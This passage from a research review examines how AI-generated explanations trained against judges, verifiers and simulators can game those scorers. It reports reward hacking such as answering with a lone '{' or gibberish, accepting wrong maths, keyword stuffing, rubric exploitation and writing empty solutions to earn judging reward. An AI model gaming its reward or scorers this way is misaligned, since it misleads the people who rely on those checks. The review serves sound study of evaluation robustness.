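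Training only the responses raised the jury's score but lowered the gain for Gemini to −0.29, so the rules now made Gemini's predictions worse. The jury's score alone would not have shown this decline. Pres and colleagues suggest that the untrained rules were vague enough for Llama and Gemini to interpret differently.

Another experiment scored explanations with a formula, which can't misread them. Llama learned to generate flips from named coins with different biases, then had to state each coin's bias. The reward was the log-probability of its own flips under the stated bias. If 70 of 100 flips are heads, stating 70% scores −61.1 nats, while 50% scores −69.3 and 90% scores −76.5. The formula has no associations or quirks to exploit, so the explainer can raise its score only by stating a bias that fits the flips better. On coins held out from training on this reward, the fit between stated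 and actual biases (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

### Explanations that mislead strong simulators

A simulator's strength can determine whether an explanation appears to help. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 investigated odd behaviour in other models. For example, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after Opus renamed the parameters a and b. Opus then wrote a report listing the likely causes and the experiments that supported them.

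Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to write reports like these about their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on Opus's reports and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on its own investigations. The training did not use scores from a simulator.

Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, both with the transcript alone and with the model's explanation added. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

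Suppose the explanations imply the right prediction 65% of the time. A weak simulator that would be right 55% of the time without them gains 10 percentage points of accuracy by following them, while a strong simulator that would be right 80% of the time loses 15.

This shows that a weak simulator can give a positive score to explanations that mislead a better reader. Training would reinforce those explanations if it used the weak simulator and penalise them if it used a strong one. This is not itself an example of training that exploited a weak simulator, since the explanations imitated written reports.

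Strong simulators already predict well from the transcript, so even a correct explanation may receive a low score. Karvonen and colleagues found that neither NLA descriptions nor two other tools for reading activations improved Opus 4.8's predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

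### What happens when the judge gets stronger

None of these simulator studies trained explanations against a range of weak and strong simulators, but researchers have done the equivalent with model judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics against a frozen judge that read each solution but not the reference answer. The table shows a half-billion-parameter model trained against three Qwen2.5 judges, each with a threshold set to accept 80% of correct solutions before training.

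| Judge's size | Test answers accepted | Test answers correct | Wrong training answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% | 45% to 99% |
| 3 billion | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% | 27% to 86% |
| 7 billion | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% | 16% to 47% |

The stronger judges were harder to fool, but even the largest ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers. One accepted solution had every step right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Size alone was a poor guide to how easily a judge was fooled, since Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B ended up accepting 76% and 89% of wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter judge may not be why the small model trained against it failed to improve, because rewarding correct answers didn't detectably help that model either.

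Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using rewards from a verifier that checked each response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics, but its scores were not used as rewards.

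With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the verifier but rejected by all three panel members rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the reward tracked the panel's score, and the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, such as marking a two-part requirement as satisfied when only half of it was met, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

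The stronger verifier did not prevent the responses from getting worse in ways the rubric overlooked. In medicine, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model on 86% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little of it penalised errors or irrelevant material.

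### Accuracy on ordinary text

A verifier can also become more accurate and easier to fool at the same time. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a program to check mathematical answers against references, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to review the answers the program rejected. Fine-tuning this verifier model raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall (the share of correct answers it recognised) from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 steps of training another model against it, the reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long gibberish.

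The same training did not lead to exploitation of the original verifier, even though empty symbols fooled it in 24% of direct tests. A flaw only affects training if the explainer produces text that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a model learned to exploit a deliberately flawed judge after the judge had accepted about 300 bad answers. In another run, the model wrote only five responses of the relevant kinds in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. A more capable explainer might find flaws that a weaker one never reaches, so a frozen scorer that looks safe now may be exploited later.

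It also matters whether a verifier's errors make its scores too high or too low. Arunkumar and colleagues found that training exploited verifiers that were too generous towards behaviour the model could produce. Another faulty verifier scored explanations well below their true quality, but training on it still raised that quality from 0.73 to 0.84 and 0.88 in two runs. An average error rate can't distinguish these cases, because it counts undeserved rewards and undeserved penalties alike.

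Researchers can make frozen scorers more robust without making them larger. A 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning resisted nearly all of Huang and colleagues' attacks and stayed accurate during training. The much larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12% of the attacks on average. Training a scorer to resist deliberately misleading text, called *adversarial training*, also helps. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), models trained against such scorers drifted less from their original wording, and a separate model rated their responses higher.

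### From judges to information scores

These results apply only partly to information scores, which are always computed against the recorded answer. A judge that accepts "{" on every question gives it full reward every time, but an information score rewards "{" only if it makes the recorded answer more likely. If the symbol appears in every case, its average score can't exceed the scorer's prior error. This limit is useful when the scorer doesn't see the question, but it may be loose otherwise, because the prior error then includes everything the scorer hasn't yet computed from the question.

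Keyword stuffing is a closer parallel, since both judges and information scores can respond to individual words regardless of the argument. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser identified terms that raised a judge's scores for written rationales, then rewrote the instructions so that every rationale began with them. The scores rose although the new wording added nothing. An information scorer that strongly associated those terms with the target would create the same incentive.

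Leakage resembles the rubric case even more closely. GPT-OSS-120B applied its rubrics well, but the rubrics rewarded the wrong thing. Similarly, an explanation that only states the answer gets a high score even if the scorer makes no mistakes.

Direct evidence on whether stronger models make better information scorers is mixed. Information scores resisted most fixed edits better than judges did, but no comparable study has trained explainers against information scorers of increasing strength. Qiu and colleagues tested a fixed collection of answers and found that the score correlated less with correctness as the scorer grew larger. Capable scorers may also solve a task without using the explanation, as Poché and colleagues suspected theirs did.

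### Frozen and co-trained scorers

Freezing the scorer stops it from learning new conventions from the explainer, but it also leaves the scorer's existing mistakes in place for the explainer to find throughout training. Updating the scorer can remove some of these mistakes. It can also keep the scorer matched to the explainer, which was the purpose of NOVER's synchronized scorer.

An NLA's reconstructor corrects its mistakes at every training step, but it can do so by learning the verbalizer's habits, which doesn't help an outside reader.

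Joint training can also reward a model for writing solutions that are easy to judge rather than correct. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. If the training includes pairs of wrong solutions, the model can write empty solutions, which are easy to reject, and earn a high reward for judging them correctly.

### Checking the gains with someone else

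A held-out reader can reveal when the reward no longer tracks how useful the explanations are, though it doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the scorer. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, performance on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 under the weak verifier and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward kept rising.

Log-probabilities can also help with this kind of check. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the log-probabilities it assigned to them with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write as if the rubric were there. The gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and indicated roughly when to stop training. Training did not reward the model for narrowing the gap, so these results don't show that the gap would work as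 a reward.

When explanations are meant for people, people are the most relevant held-out readers. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write explanations that help people decide whether a text was written by a person or an AI. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a simulator to predict them. The reward was the log-probability that the frozen simulator gave to the correct decision, with penalties for length and unusual wording.

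Given two explanations of the same text, the simulator identified the more helpful one only 64% of the time. Yet in a new experiment, people who read the trained explanations made the right decision 63.8% of the time, at least 8 percentage points higher than with any alternative. One alternative used the same method but fitted its simulator to Qwen's imitation of human decisions. Matching the simulator to the intended readers therefore seems to have mattered more than using a capable model in their place.

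These results show that the explanations helped people make decisions, but not that the reasons in them were true. The explanations named features for readers to "look for" and gave no verdict, but an explainer that had already classified the text could still choose features that steered readers towards its conclusion.

### The answer that a better scorer reads better

The car with four equally likely faults shows which artifacts a better scorer can remove. The table compares the colleague from the earlier example, who is easily swayed by topical words, with an expert who isn't. Both initially give a 25% probability to the true fault, C, which is a failed starter motor. Brackets show scores in nats.

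| Note | Swayed colleague | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanic's observations | 80% (1.16) | 95% (1.34) |
| "Solenoid, relay, starter wiring" | 90% (1.28) | 25% (0) |
| "The answer is C" | 99% (1.38) | 99% (1.38) |
| "It's the fault with the longest name" | 40% (0.47) | 99% (1.38) |

The expert gives the observations more credit than the colleague does and gives the keywords none, so replacing the colleague with the expert removes an error that training could have exploited. This fails if the mechanic writes the keywords only when the starter has failed, because the keywords are then leakage too.

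The expert also doesn't penalise the bare answer, and understands a disguised answer much better than the colleague does. So if researchers add a penalty for stating the answer openly, a better scorer increases the reward for hinting at it in ways the penalty misses.

A held-out reader that has to predict the same fault won't reveal the exploitation either, because stating the bare answer helps every reader. The reader needs a different problem to solve, as in Macina and colleagues' tutoring test.
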